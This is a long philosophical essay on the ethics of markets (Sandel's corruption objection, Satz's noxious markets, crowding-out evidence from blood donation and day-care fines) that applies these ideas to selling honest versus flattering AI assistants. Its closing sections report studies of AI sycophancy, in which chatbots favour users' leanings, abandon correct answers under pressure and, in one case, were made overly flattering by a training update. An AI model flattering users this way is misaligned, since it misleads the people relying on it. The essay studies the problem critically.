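In *Market Reasoning as Moral Reasoning*, Sandel (2013) separates two objections to selling a good. The fairness objection is that a sale is unjust because inequality or need lies behind it. For example, a hungry peasant who agrees to sell a kidney to feed his family may have had little choice. The corruption objection is that selling some goods degrades them, even when the exchange is fair. Sandel says that to corrupt a good is to value it in a lower way than is appropriate to it, and he refers readers to Anderson for this idea. A market in children would face both objections, because it would leave poorer parents with fewer chances to adopt and could erode the norm that parents love their children unconditionally.

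In Washington, lobbyists who want seats at Congressional hearings hire companies that pay people, some of them homeless, to queue for them. One company charged $50 an hour. For the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage cases in 2013, some people queued five days in advance, and a seat cost about $6,000. This is unfair to citizens who cannot pay. Sandel imagines addressing that unfairness by taxing the lobbyists to fund vouchers, so that ordinary citizens could hire queuers too. He thinks the practice would still be objectionable, because Congress would be treating access to its deliberations as a product, when that access ought to express equal citizenship. A lottery for non-transferable tickets might do that better than a queue or a price.

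Fairer bargaining cannot resolve this second complaint, because the complaint is not about whether people consent under fair conditions. If poor users of AI assistants go without candid answers because they cannot afford them, equal incomes would remove that problem. But customers with equal incomes might still pay more for flattery than for candour, and people who think honesty should not depend on customer demand would still object.

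The corruption objection depends on a view of what the good is for, which other people may reject. Sandel accepts this in *Keeping Markets in Their Place*, a reply to critics in Boston Review. Satz thinks that worries about corruption give little guidance on where to use markets. Sandel replies that people disagree about fairness too. He also separates objecting to a market from deciding what the law should do about it. Someone who objects to commercial surrogacy might want courts to stop enforcing the contracts but still oppose a ban.

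Brennan and Jaworski can still dismiss much talk of degradation as a semiotic objection, but evidence that payment changes people's behaviour would be harder to dismiss that way.

### Compensation and fines

Paying people to accept a burden can make them less willing to accept it, because payment can weaken their moral or civic motives. This effect, called crowding out, contradicts the standard economic prediction that payment makes people more willing.

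In 1993 economists surveyed residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss mountain village of 2,100 people that was a possible site for radioactive waste. According to Sandel's Boston Review essay, 51% said they would vote to accept the site if parliament chose their village. When the economists asked again, this time offering each resident a yearly payment, support fell to 25%, and raising the offer to as much as $8,700 a person made no difference. Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee, who led the study, concluded that many villagers had been willing to accept the site out of public spirit and saw the money as an attempt to buy their votes. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that the fall from 51% to 25% came from a survey of 305 residents, and that in another survey, of 206 residents, support fell about half as far, from 41.0% to 27.4%.

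Of those who refused the paid version, 83% said that they could not be bribed. This supports the economists' reading, but less strongly than it first appears. If three-quarters of the residents refused, that 83% made up about 62% of everyone surveyed. Only 51% had favoured the site before anyone mentioned money, so some of the people who said they could not be bribed had already opposed it. The residents were also only saying how they would vote, which did not commit them to anything.

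Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, observed actual behaviour. They studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay when parents came late. After four weeks of counting late pickups, the researchers introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres. Parents who were at least ten minutes late had to pay 10 shekels per child, or about $2.70, when the monthly fee was about $380. At the start of week 17 the centres dropped the fine without explanation. Averaging the figures for the individual centres gives these weekly numbers of late pickups per centre:

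| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late pickups roughly doubled and did not come down again when the fine ended.

Sandel explains this as a change of norms. A fine expresses disapproval, whereas a fee is just a price. Parents who had felt guilty about imposing on a teacher now treated the fine as a fee and saw themselves as paying the teacher to work longer, although the money actually went to the owners. In Cato Unbound, Brennan and Jaworski offer another explanation, which they think fits the evidence equally well. Parents had assumed that lateness was a serious inconvenience, and they inferred from the low fine that it was not.

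Gneezy and Rustichini suggest a third possibility. The contract did not say what would happen to parents who were often late, so parents may have feared something drastic, such as losing their child's place. They then learned from the fine that a small payment was the worst they had to expect. Parents would not forget this, which explains why lateness stayed high in the four weeks after the fine was removed. The change-of-norms account needs an extra rule to explain those weeks, which Gneezy and Rustichini call "Once a commodity, always a commodity". They concede that needing three norms to explain three facts may not look ideal. They could not rule out either of their explanations.

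Another of their experiments offers some support for the idea that norms changed. They paid people a flat 60 shekels to attempt 50 questions from an IQ test. Those promised an extra tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those offered no bonus. These participants had no penalty to fear, so learning what the penalty was can't explain the result. But they may also have taken the tiny bonus as a sign that correct answers hardly mattered, which is close to Brennan and Jaworski's reading of the fines.

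A French town got the opposite result from Haifa's. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied Asnières-sur-Seine, which began fining late parents at its 32 municipal children's centres in January 2013. Late pickups fell by nearly 40%, from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had included parents in the working group that designed the scheme. It justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff, and said little about the cost, only about €9,000 a year. When the council adopted the scheme, the mayor complained of a parent who arrived an hour late without apologising, after people had seen him out shopping. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort.

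Deschamps and Pénin credit these features with the success. Their evidence is weaker than the Haifa experiment's because it compares two years in a single town. Lateness was also much rarer in Asnières to begin with, at about five cases per centre per month, compared with eight a week in Haifa. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that every charge turns an obligation into a purchase. Frey and Jegen had already surveyed the research in *Motivation Crowding Theory* (2000) and found compelling evidence for both crowding out and crowding in, where an outside incentive strengthens the original motive.

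### Paying for blood

The best-known argument about payment and altruism concerns blood. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), the British sociologist Richard Titmuss compared Britain, where volunteers gave all the blood for transfusions, with the United States, where commercial blood banks also bought some, typically from poor people. He argued that the American system led to shortages, waste, higher costs and more contaminated blood, and that commerce was driving out voluntary donors. He also thought that sellers, unlike volunteers, had a reason to hide illnesses.

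Niza, Tung and Marteau (2013) point out in *Incentivizing Blood Donation* that, contrary to a common belief, Titmuss did not predict that payment would reduce the total amount of blood. Paid donors could replace the volunteers they drove away, so the number of donations is a poor guide to what has happened to donors' motives, although most of the later studies measured it.

Some of those studies did find fewer donors. In *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, Mellström and Johannesson (2005) ran a field experiment that offered some people a payment for becoming donors, let others choose between keeping the payment and giving it to charity, and offered a third group no payment. Among women, offering payment cut the supply of donors by almost half, and adding the choice to give it to charity fully reversed the fall. Among men, the groups did not differ significantly. Niza and colleagues are cautious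 about this result because the difference between men and women emerged only in a later analysis and larger studies have not reproduced it.

Niza and colleagues searched for randomised studies of incentives for blood donation published up to 2011. They found seven, covering 93,328 people, and could pool the results of five. The odds of donating were 1.22 times as high with an incentive as without one (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.63), so the data are compatible with a small fall, no effect or a fairly large rise. The incentives were small, worth $3 to $15. Niza and colleagues found no evidence that payment reduced donations, but concluded that Titmuss was right to call it inefficient, because it raised costs without bringing in more blood.

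Economists who did not limit their studies to small rewards took a more favourable view of rewarding blood donors. In a field experiment, Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (*Rewarding Altruism?*) found that rewards increased donations overall. Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues (*The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives*) found that in Argentina only the more valuable rewards brought in more donors, and that the blood was no less safe. University of Toronto Mississauga's *Economic incentives increase blood donations with no safety effects, says UTM research* describes a 40% rise in annual donations in Italy among donors who got a paid day off work. Macis argues that the earlier pessimism came from uncontrolled studies, surveys and hypothetical questions, and that field evidence from real donations refutes it.

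The size of the reward may explain much of the conflict. A free T-shirt or a $5 gift card is probably too small to attract many people who would not have come anyway. Satz (2019), in *Do Markets Drive Out Traditional Values?*, considers crowding out real but avoidable, and writes that research has proved the economist Kenneth Arrow wrong to doubt that a market in blood would reduce giving. That seems too strong a claim about the supply of blood, because Arrow's view has held up rather well in the field experiments.

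The evidence on motives is less reassuring. Lacetera and colleagues found that people given a surprise reward were less likely to donate later than people given nothing. The rise in total donations could hide such a loss, since the rewards also brought in other people. But rewards do not always have this effect. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* discusses a review of 19 studies in which payment helped smokers quit. When the payments ended, those smokers did no worse than smokers who had never been paid. Nine weight-loss trials also found no lasting harm.

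Rewards may affect honesty too. Blood services ask donors about risks such as recent tattoos and travel, and turn some away. *Wellness testing in blood donation* warns that donors who come for free health tests may keep quiet about these risks, because they could lose tests worth hundreds of dollars by answering honestly. It cites a Brazilian study in which donors who came to get an HIV test were significantly less likely than regular volunteers to disclose risky behaviour. Self-interest can explain this even if the rewards don't make donors less altruistic.

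### Is altruism a scarce resource?

Arrow also objected to relying on altruism when a price could work instead. He wrote that society should not "use up recklessly the scarce resources of altruistic motivation". If people's generosity is limited, buying blood leaves more generosity for purposes that markets cannot serve. As Sandel recounts, the Cambridge economist Dennis Robertson made a similar case in 1954, saying that economists help society to economise on love. Lawrence Summers repeated the idea in a talk at Harvard in 2003.

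Sandel finds it far-fetched that altruism is scarce and gets used up. A couple who asked little of each other for years, to save their love for emergencies, would probably have less of it when an emergency came. He compares altruism and civic spirit to muscles, which exercise strengthens, and cites Aristotle's view that people become just by acting justly. He adds that nobody has proved the scarcity view empirically.

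Nobody seems to have proved the muscle view either, and both views fit some cases. After a double shift, a nurse may have little patience left for her family, although years of nursing have probably made her more patient. So Arrow's advice may be sound over a week but bad over a lifetime. Arrow also assumes that creating a market doesn't change the gift. Sandel disputes this for blood, because people who could sell a pint may start to see giving it away as foolish, or wonder whether their gift takes income from someone who needs it.

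Some research covers markets in general rather than single payments. Brennan and Jaworski cite work by Herbert Gintis, Joseph Henrich and others, who generally find that people in market societies are more fair, trusting and generous than people in traditional or socialist ones. Sandel replies that he opposes a society in which everything is for sale, not a market economy. The two positions are compatible, because trade with strangers could teach people to keep their word even if paying them for a particular favour made them less willing to do it for free.

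Satz reports an experiment that seems to support the opposite conclusion. Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames gave people money to divide between a private account and a public one, which paid everyone more if all contributed. Across eleven versions, people put an average of about 49% into the public account, but first-year economics graduate students put in only 20%. Their training may have made them less cooperative, or less cooperative people may choose to study economics. We can't tell which from this result alone.

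### What a lost motive is worth

Even a perfect experiment could not show that a motive was worth keeping. Suppose villagers carry a rich landowner's luggage out of deference, then refuse to do it for free once a hotel starts paying porters. Payment has crowded out their deference, but few people would want it back. Sandel accepts the general point in his reply to critics in Boston Review. He writes that research can show that markets displace a norm, but whether the norm deserves protection is a philosophical question.

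Sandel gives two reasons to care about the norms in his examples. The economic reason is that a government that loses its citizens' public spirit has to pay for what they used to do willingly. The ethical reason is that paying people can bypass persuasion. The residents of Wolfenschiessen had to consider the risks of the waste and the country's need to put it somewhere, and a large enough payment would have let everyone skip that discussion. The ethical reason would apply even if the payment had worked.

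Motives also matter more when nobody can check the result. Niza and colleagues note that concern about paid plasma donors has eased because commercial suppliers can now destroy viruses while separating the plasma, so patients depend less on donors' honesty. Someone who asks an AI assistant about an unfamiliar illness often cannot check the answer and has to rely on the motives of the people who built the assistant.

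### Whose motives could a sale crowd out?

None of these studies involved AI assistants, and even applying findings about one part of the body to another is controversial. *A fair exchange*, which argues for compensating living kidney donors in England, expresses doubt that results from low-stakes, repeatable blood donation apply to giving up a kidney once. *An Even Fairer Exchange* proposes letting those donors direct the money to charity, partly to guard against crowding out. Anyone who claims that selling an assistant's conduct will crowd out motives first has to specify whose motives they mean.

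Payment seems most likely to change the motives of the developer's staff. Satz points out that no employment contract can specify everything an employer needs, so employers also depend on their workers' honesty and commitment. Testing an assistant for sycophancy depends on these too, because nobody can list in advance every way an answer might flatter. Sandel accepts Anderson's suggestion that professionalism is a separate motive, not a point between self-interest and altruism. If a company tied testers' bonuses to subscriptions, people who used to report a flattering model as a defect might start to weigh the flattery against the revenue. This is a guess based on research on other payments. Staff already work for a salary, and a bonus for catching flattery might strengthen their professional pride, as the French fines may have strengthened parents' sense of obligation.

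Paying might also change how users behave. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that people accept free help with restraint but buy as much of a service as they find convenient. Someone who asks a friend for reassurance usually stops before the friend gets tired of it. A subscriber to an AI assistant has no such reason to stop, and may come to see agreement as part of what she has paid for. But a free assistant does not get tired either, so the price may matter less here than the assistant not being a person.

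Putting a price on a good could also weaken the public's motives to contribute it for free. *Ethics of Buying DNA* argues that people who see that their DNA has a price may become less willing to donate it to national research programmes. Similarly, people who answer strangers' questions on public forums might lose interest if companies sold answers based on their work. The studies of blood and fines suggest that this could happen, but they don't measure how likely it is.

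No one has established that an AI assistant has anything like a donor's motive. OpenAI's April 2025 update rewarded user approval and made ChatGPT too flattering. This happened because OpenAI changed what it was training the model to do. The result looked a little like crowding out, but the model did not reinterpret an obligation as a purchase, as the parents in Haifa may have done.

Sandel's corruption objection can apply without any such motive. He worries that a university which lets fundraising dominate will neglect truth and scholarship, and so stray from its purpose. A company that sells advice can fail in the same way, whatever is happening inside its model. If selling an assistant's conduct changes what staff and users expect of it, those expectations may be much harder to restore than an earlier model. OpenAI could go back to an earlier model, but parents in Haifa were still coming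 late four weeks after the fine had ended.

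## When does a market damage people's standing as equals?

Sandel's corruption objection is about how selling a good affects the good itself. In *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale*, Satz (2010) focuses more on how markets affect people, including those who never trade in them. Satz argues that some markets leave people unable to deal with one another as equals, and that this can be a reason to restrict a market even if it is efficient.

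Satz takes this approach partly from Adam Smith. Smith thought that markets had freed workers from dependence on a single lord, because someone with a thousand customers does not need to fear any one of them. But he thought that a man who spent his life repeating a few simple operations would become incapable of judging his country's interests. Selling labour can change the worker, unlike selling apples, which does not usually change the apples. Satz concludes that people should judge markets one at a time, and that neither efficiency nor a fair distribution of income is enough to make a market acceptable.

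### The four parameters

Satz calls a market noxious when it scores badly on one or more of four parameters: weak agency, vulnerability, extreme harm to individuals and extreme harm to society.

People have weak agency when they know too little about what they are trading, or when somebody else trades on their behalf, as parents usually do in child labour. Satz cites a study of people in India who had sold a kidney, in which 86% reported a marked decline in their health and 79% said they would not recommend selling one. Her examples also include products that rely on deception, and political information that leaves out relevant opposing views. She thinks these can be troubling even if they do no serious harm.

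People are vulnerable in a market when they have little bargaining power. A desperately poor man who sells his land for far less than it is worth may be better off than if he had kept it, but nobody with a decent alternative would have accepted the offer. A market can also make such inequalities worse. In a famine in Bangladesh, the price of rice rose beyond what the poor could pay, while rich landowners, whose tenants paid them in rice, had enough to eat and some left over to sell.

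A market does extreme harm to individuals if it leaves them destitute or without something else any decent life requires. In judging harm, Satz follows the economist Amartya Sen in considering people's say over their own lives as well as their welfare. A benign dictator's subjects could all have food and housing but would still lack that say.

Extreme harm to society means damage to the conditions that let people live together as equals, and bonded labour is one of Satz's main examples. A man who pledges his work against a loan he can never repay has to do what his lender tells him, much as a serf did. Markets can also make people servile or give a few people unaccountable power.

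These parameters are all matters of degree. A used-car buyer, for example, knows less about the car than the dealer does. A high score on one parameter, or a combination of parameters, can make a market noxious. Satz thinks people abhor the trade in "blood diamonds" because it prolongs civil wars and because most of its victims have no part in the trade, not because of what diamonds mean.

Satz does not rank the parameters or say how high a score has to be, so two people could accept the whole framework and still disagree about most of the difficult cases. Weak agency seems most useful for answering the common defence that a person agreed to a trade that went badly for her. Her agreement carries little weight if she could not have known what she was agreeing to.

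Castro and Pham (2020), in *Is the Attention Economy Noxious?*, apply the four parameters to services such as YouTube and Facebook, which sell their users' attention to advertisers. They conclude that this market scores highly on all four and should therefore be regulated. Some of their evidence is weaker than the conclusion. They report that teenagers who spent at least three hours a day on electronic devices were 35% more likely to have a suicide risk factor, but unhappy teenagers may spend more time online. They also cite a trial in which people who gave up Facebook for a week became more satisfied with their lives. The trial is better evidence that Facebook use causes harm, but being less satisfied for a week is not an extreme harm.

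The evidence of harm to society includes an experiment in which groups of liberals and groups of conservatives discussed political issues, and almost every group ended up with more extreme views. But the same thing would presumably have happened in a forum not funded by advertising. To blame the market, Castro and Pham need to show that selling attention makes this polarization worse. Their best evidence is a former YouTube engineer's statement that watch time was the priority there and everything else was a distraction.

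### Bans and alternatives

Calling a market noxious does not mean that the law should ban it. The government can instead require sellers to provide information that people lack, or give desperate people money or another source of the good. A ban can make matters worse, for example by driving children out of legal work and into prostitution. Satz (2023) adds in *Democracy & "Noxious" Markets* that almost every country forbids kidney sales, yet a black market thrives.

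Satz's discussion of toxic waste shows that the remedy for a harmful market depends on what is wrong with it. Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, wrote in a leaked memo that the economic logic of dumping toxic waste in the lowest-wage country was "impeccable". His reasoning was that illness costs less in lost earnings where wages are low, so a poor country should be willing to take the waste for a price that a rich one would pay. Satz replies that poor countries are in a weak bargaining position, and that their governments may not represent the people who live near the dump. A trade that benefits both countries could leave those people much worse off. More aid would improve the poor country's bargaining position but would not fix a corrupt government, and neither aid nor better government would make the waste safe.

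### What people need in order to be equals

For Satz, a society of equals is one in which people can make claims on each other without having to beg or push anyone around. Citizens of a democracy need more than this, because they also make laws together. Satz follows the British sociologist T. H. Marshall, who held that citizenship requires equal political and civil rights and a decent minimum of economic welfare.

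Some of these requirements are for particular goods that money cannot replace. An adult who never learned to read may prefer cash to lessons, but cash will not enable her to follow the documents if she has to serve on a jury. Satz therefore thinks that society should guarantee schooling itself, whatever people would have paid for it. In the 2010 book she allows that private schools could exist alongside a public right to education. By 2023 she acknowledges that her argument suggests banning them, because they pass class divisions from one generation to the next.

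Satz uses the *Titanic* to show why equal incomes might not be enough to make a market acceptable. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote that the ship had enough lifeboats for first class, while passengers in steerage were expected to go down with it. Satz imagines a version in which all the passengers have the same money and know the risks, and some choose cheaper tickets without a lifeboat place. She still objects, because employers could insist that their staff travel on those tickets. And if the ship sank, people in the lifeboats would have to push others away, or could sell them a seat in return for a lifetime of service.

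A minimum standard of safety for everyone would meet this objection, and people could still pay for more. Satz thinks some goods call for greater equality, partly because powerful people who can buy their way out of a shared problem may do less to fix it. Officials whose own children go to good private schools may find it easier to cut the budget for public ones. She cites the philosopher Jonathan Wolff's suggestion that a captain guaranteed a place in a lifeboat might steer a riskier course. By the same reasoning, if executives and legislators all had candid AI assistants, they would have less reason to worry about assistants that flatter users on cheaper plans.

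### A market in votes

The economist James Tobin said that any good second-year graduate student could prove that a trade in votes would benefit both buyers and sellers. Satz agrees that such a trade could benefit both but still opposes it.

In the 2010 book she gives two reasons against a market in votes. The poor would be far more likely than the rich to sell, so power would end up with the rich. And voting is supposed to follow a shared discussion of the common good, whereas a market treats votes as expressions of private preference. In 2023 she sets the first reason aside by assuming the traders are fully informed and have equal market power.

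Suppose a town of 1,001 voters, all with the same income, is deciding whether to build a stadium. The stadium is worth $1,000 to each of its 300 supporters and would cost each of its 701 opponents $100 in noise and traffic. The opponents would win an ordinary vote. But the supporters can win by 501 to 500 if they buy 201 of the opponents' votes at $150 each, or about $100 per supporter. Each supporter then gains about $900, and each seller gains $50 after allowing for the noise and traffic.

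The other 500 opponents lose $100 each, but that loss may not be what is wrong with the trade. The supporters could afford to pay all 701 opponents $150, at a cost of about $350 per supporter, and every voter would then come out ahead. A defender of the market could add that the trade takes account of how strongly people feel, which ordinary voting ignores.

Satz answers that the trade breaks the rule of one person, one vote, and that voters do not fully own what they are selling. She does not develop the point about ownership at length, but the stadium example suggests a possible argument. The result binds the town's children and future residents, who had no votes to sell and who have some claim on the voters' honest judgement about what would be good for the town. An opponent who thinks the stadium would be bad for the town but sells his vote anyway has taken money for something he owed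 to other people.

Many voters think only of themselves and still keep the right to vote. Satz's argument therefore has to rest on the purpose of voting, not on how people actually vote. That makes it similar to the kind of claim she criticises in Sandel.

### The dispute with Sandel

In Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition*, a response to Sandel, Satz accepts that selling destroys a few goods, such as friendship. In other cases, she sees little connection between how people value a thing and whether they sell it. A religious woman can buy a Bible without thinking its price expresses its worth. The bookseller may think it is a collection of fables, and they can still agree on a price. Satz considers it one of the great virtues of markets that people can trade without first agreeing on what a thing means.

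She thinks a liberal society gives people the right to be crude, even when a sale reflects a poor way of valuing something, as buying a wedding toast may.

Satz thinks that inequality usually explains the reactions that Sandel attributes to corruption. In a kidney chain, a patient's relative gives a kidney to a stranger, whose own relative gives one to another patient, and so on. These people are bartering organs, yet chains trouble the public much less than kidney sales do. She thinks this is because money buys no priority in a chain, so rich and poor patients have the same standing.

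Sandel could explain the same reaction differently, since the donors in a chain act out of love for a particular patient. Patients are also not all equal in a chain, because someone with no willing friend or relative cannot join one. A better test would be a market that raised none of Satz's concerns. Satz compares several ways to supply kidneys, and one comes close to this. It pays people for organs that surgeons remove only after their death. She gives it a low score on all four parameters, provided that it does not tempt anyone to hasten a donor's death. People who still find it repugnant are probably relying on something like the corruption objection.

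Sandel replies that people disagree about fairness too, so Satz cannot reject his approach merely because it is contestable. He writes in Boston Review that he suspects her real reason is a liberal reluctance to let politics judge between ways of living. He thinks this reluctance has impoverished public debate and left people ill equipped to deal with the growing role of markets.

Satz does have to judge which goods people need as equals, and she can't rely on their preferences to do so. She borrows an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which a starving person would rather build a monument to her god than eat properly. Other people may have a duty to feed her but no duty to help with the monument, even though she wants it more. Ranking the starving person's claims by need implies nothing about the attitude anyone should take towards food. Similarly, Satz has to know what reading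 enables a citizen to do, but she doesn't have to believe that learning is sacred or that tutors should work for free.

She cannot avoid interpreting what some goods mean. Her view that votes express judgements about the common good is an interpretation of voting, much like those Sandel and Anderson offer of other practices. She also writes that many Americans would dislike a market in places in a cinema queue because waiting one's turn has come to symbolise equality. Her 2023 essay cites Sandel for the point that hiring private soldiers changes the meaning of citizenship.

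So Satz relies on some judgements about what goods mean, but far fewer than Sandel does, and they mostly concern citizenship. This is an advantage because people can agree on whether an illiterate juror can do the job, which is largely a question of fact, without agreeing about surrogacy or wedding toasts. Sandel is right that equality can be disputed too, but a democracy already treats its citizens as equals by giving them one vote each, so it can hardly be neutral about whether they are equals.

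This restraint narrows Satz's theory. Someone who objects to the sale of honest answers on her grounds would have to show that people need those answers to avoid serious harm or to take part in society as equals. That seems easier to show for information about an election than for feedback on a poem.

### When paying brings more supply

Satz also thinks the case for a market depends on how much it would increase the supply of the good. If a good is badly needed and its supply is elastic, meaning that a higher price brings much more of it onto the market, Satz sees a strong initial case for allowing a market. If supply is fixed, a market only affects who gets the good, and society can distribute it equally or by need without reducing the supply.

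The supply of votes is fixed, so a market can only redistribute them. The effect on the supply of kidneys is less clear, because payment might attract some donors and put off others. For Satz, even a large increase would not settle whether kidneys should be sold. She cites the anthropologist Lawrence Cohen, who found that in parts of India where kidney sales were common, lenders put extra pressure on people who owed them money. If lenders come to treat kidneys as collateral, people who refuse to sell theirs may find it harder to borrow.

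Satz does not discuss AI assistants, but her point about supply applies to them. Revenue pays for building better models, which is a good reason to let companies charge. It is a weaker reason to deny candid answers to users on the cheap plan, because giving one user a candid answer does not leave fewer for others. A company would have to argue that the extra subscriptions it gains this way pay for improvements that eventually reach everyone.

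Someone who wanted to apply Satz's approach to a particular good could start with these questions:

| Consideration | Questions |
|---|---|
| Weak agency | Do people understand what they are trading? Is anyone trading on another person's behalf? |
| Vulnerability | Would they accept these terms if they had a decent alternative? |
| Extreme harm to individuals | Does the market leave anyone destitute, or without a say over their own life? |
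| Extreme harm to society | Does it make people servile, or less able to take part as equal citizens? |
| Supply | Would a market produce much more of the good, or only decide who gets it? |
| Remedy | Would information, money, a guaranteed minimum or a ban help, and could any of them make things worse? |

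## Would people choose an honest assistant if the choice were left to them?

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that now makes Claude, proposed that an AI assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. They define alignment as the degree to which two agents rank outcomes in the same way. They infer that an aligned assistant should be honest because people value honesty, either for its own sake or for what it brings them. If people did not value it "even on reflection", an aligned assistant presumably would not be honest.

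On this view, honesty follows from helpfulness and harmlessness, and Askell and colleagues list it separately mostly for practical reasons. An honest answer can hurt someone's feelings, but they suggest that such conflicts are superficial if all three requirements amount to serving the person's interests.

This argument dates from 2021, and Anthropic and others may justify honesty differently now. But if honesty matters because people value it, then how much they value it is a question of fact. Someone who would leave honesty to demand could go further and say that companies need no separate duty of honesty because customers who value it will reward it, but Askell and colleagues do not argue this.

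Whether the step works depends partly on what counts as evidence of what people value. People may say in a survey that they value one thing, rate another highest, and pay for a third.

In surveys, people say they want honesty from AI. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, asked 228 Americans what support they would want with a personal problem. Those asked about an AI system wanted sympathy and validation much less than those asked about a friend or relative did, but the two groups wanted practical advice about equally. Respondents gave up nothing by answering this way, though, and few people would tell a researcher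 that they hope to be flattered.

### More flattery than usual

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested what a flattering adviser does to people's decisions and whether people want a more flattering one. In March 2026, about 1,500 American adults each made ten decisions from a set of 30 that economists often study, such as sharing money with a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings or estimating a tax bill. Most involved real money.

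Participants first said which way they were leaning. In some tasks they then decided without help. In others they talked for about three minutes with a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot ran on one of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. One version imitated an ordinary consumer assistant. The other had the same instructions, plus one to help participants feel confident in the way they were leaning. Each task was randomly assigned to one of these three conditions.

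The ordinary version was already sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations for and against the choices, and had another language model record which ones the chatbot raised. The ordinary version was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration that supported the participant's leaning. The difference was 59 points for the more sycophantic version.

To see whether this pushed people towards extremes, Conlon and Schwardmann compared participants who had leaned towards a higher choice, such as giving the stranger more, with those who had leaned towards a lower one. Let β₁ be the effect of a chat on the first group's choices and β₂ its effect on the second group's. The change in the gap between the groups is then β₁ − β₂. For the ordinary chatbot, in standard deviations, this was

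−0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216.

People who had leaned high and people who had leaned low moved toward each other. The groups were about 1.03 standard deviations apart without a chat, and talking to the chatbot closed about a fifth of that gap.

As well as moving closer together, participants became more accurate in tasks with a correct answer, where their errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot raised enough points that people had overlooked to outweigh its bias. The more sycophantic version left the gap about as wide as it was with no chat, so flattery cancelled the moderating effect of the advice. It also left participants surer of their choices than the ordinary version did, although it seems to have reduced their errors by less.

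Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 85% correctly predicted that the ordinary chatbot would be sycophantic. But 82% thought talking to a sycophantic chatbot would push choices further apart, and only 10% predicted it would draw them together as strongly as it did.

After each chat, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they would like the same one again, a choice that took effect for a random 1% of them. On five-point scales, they rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this difference is only weakly significant. Conlon and Schwardmann call this strong evidence against demand for greater sycophancy. The results make a large unmet demand for flattery unlikely, at least for decisions like these, but the differences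 are so small that a company could probably make its assistant more flattering and lose very few users. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 had a larger effect, raising the share of people who wanted the same chatbot again by over five percentage points.

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the experiment's standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All 54 supported the user's leaning more than they opposed it. All were less sycophantic than the experiment's flattering chatbot, and 35 were also less sycophantic than its ordinary one. Sycophancy had shown no significant upward trend since 2024. So companies could have made more flattering models but had not. The comparison used only each model's first reply, so it would miss a model that starts out balanced and gives way when the user objects.

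The 30 tasks also leave out the situations where people most want to hear that they are right. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that flattery may do more harm where someone's identity or pride is at stake. They point to Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts and to research on politically agreeable chatbots.

### Less flattery than usual

Unlike Conlon and Schwardmann, Naveed and Fain tested a chatbot that flattered less than usual. They used four versions of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini. They told the "objective" version to judge claims on their merits, stay respectful, and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The "soft-sycophantic" version was supportive and disagreed only gently. They told the "hard-sycophantic" version to put agreement ahead of accuracy. The baseline had no special instructions.

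Naveed and Fain first ran automated tests on the four versions. In one test, a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, and the researchers recorded how often the model's final answer was right. They then had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of the versions and rate the experience on five-point scales.

| Version | Correct after pressure | Satisfaction compared with the objective version |
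|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 0.64 points higher |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | 0.47 points higher |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | 0.52 points higher |

All four versions scored between 53% and 54.3% on a general knowledge test in which nobody challenged their answers, but some gave up correct answers far more readily under pressure. Participants were nonetheless least satisfied with the objective version, and trusted it less than the baseline. They also found it the least respectful, although it had been instructed to be respectful.

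Naveed and Fain warn against concluding from the table that people prefer false answers, because the accuracy figures and the ratings come from different tasks. The policy questions were whether social media companies should moderate more strictly, whether a four-day week should become standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. None has an agreed answer, so the objective version's main strength, accuracy, was of little use to the people rating it. They did notice more disagreement. Their confidence in their own opinion fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the baseline. Few people enjoy losing confidence in their opinions, even though a good adviser will sometimes have this effect.

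In a second study, 198 other people wrote two emails, one complaining to a shop and one to a property manager, and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions. Those who had the objective version added about 15 words on average, and those who had the baseline added about 9. The quality of the finished emails did not differ detectably. If frank criticism often makes so little difference to the result, customers have little reason to put up with the discomfort. But the emails were fairly easy to write, and frank criticism might help more on a harder task.

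### How both results can be true

Neither experiment found that people gave better ratings to an assistant that flattered more than usual. In Naveed and Fain's study, satisfaction rose by 0.64 points from the objective version to the baseline, then fell by about 0.12 from the baseline to the hard-sycophantic version, a difference too small to be reliable. So approval seems to rise as an assistant becomes more agreeable, up to about the level of existing products, and then level off.

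One explanation is that companies have already found the level of flattery that users like. A bakery that has spent years adjusting its cakes to customers' taste will find that few of them want more sugar, even if the cakes are already very sweet. Conlon and Schwardmann say their results are consistent with this kind of adjustment. If companies have made it, the lack of demand for more flattery is not evidence that users want honesty. The backlash against OpenAI's April 2025 update also fits this explanation, because that model was much more flattering than users were used to.

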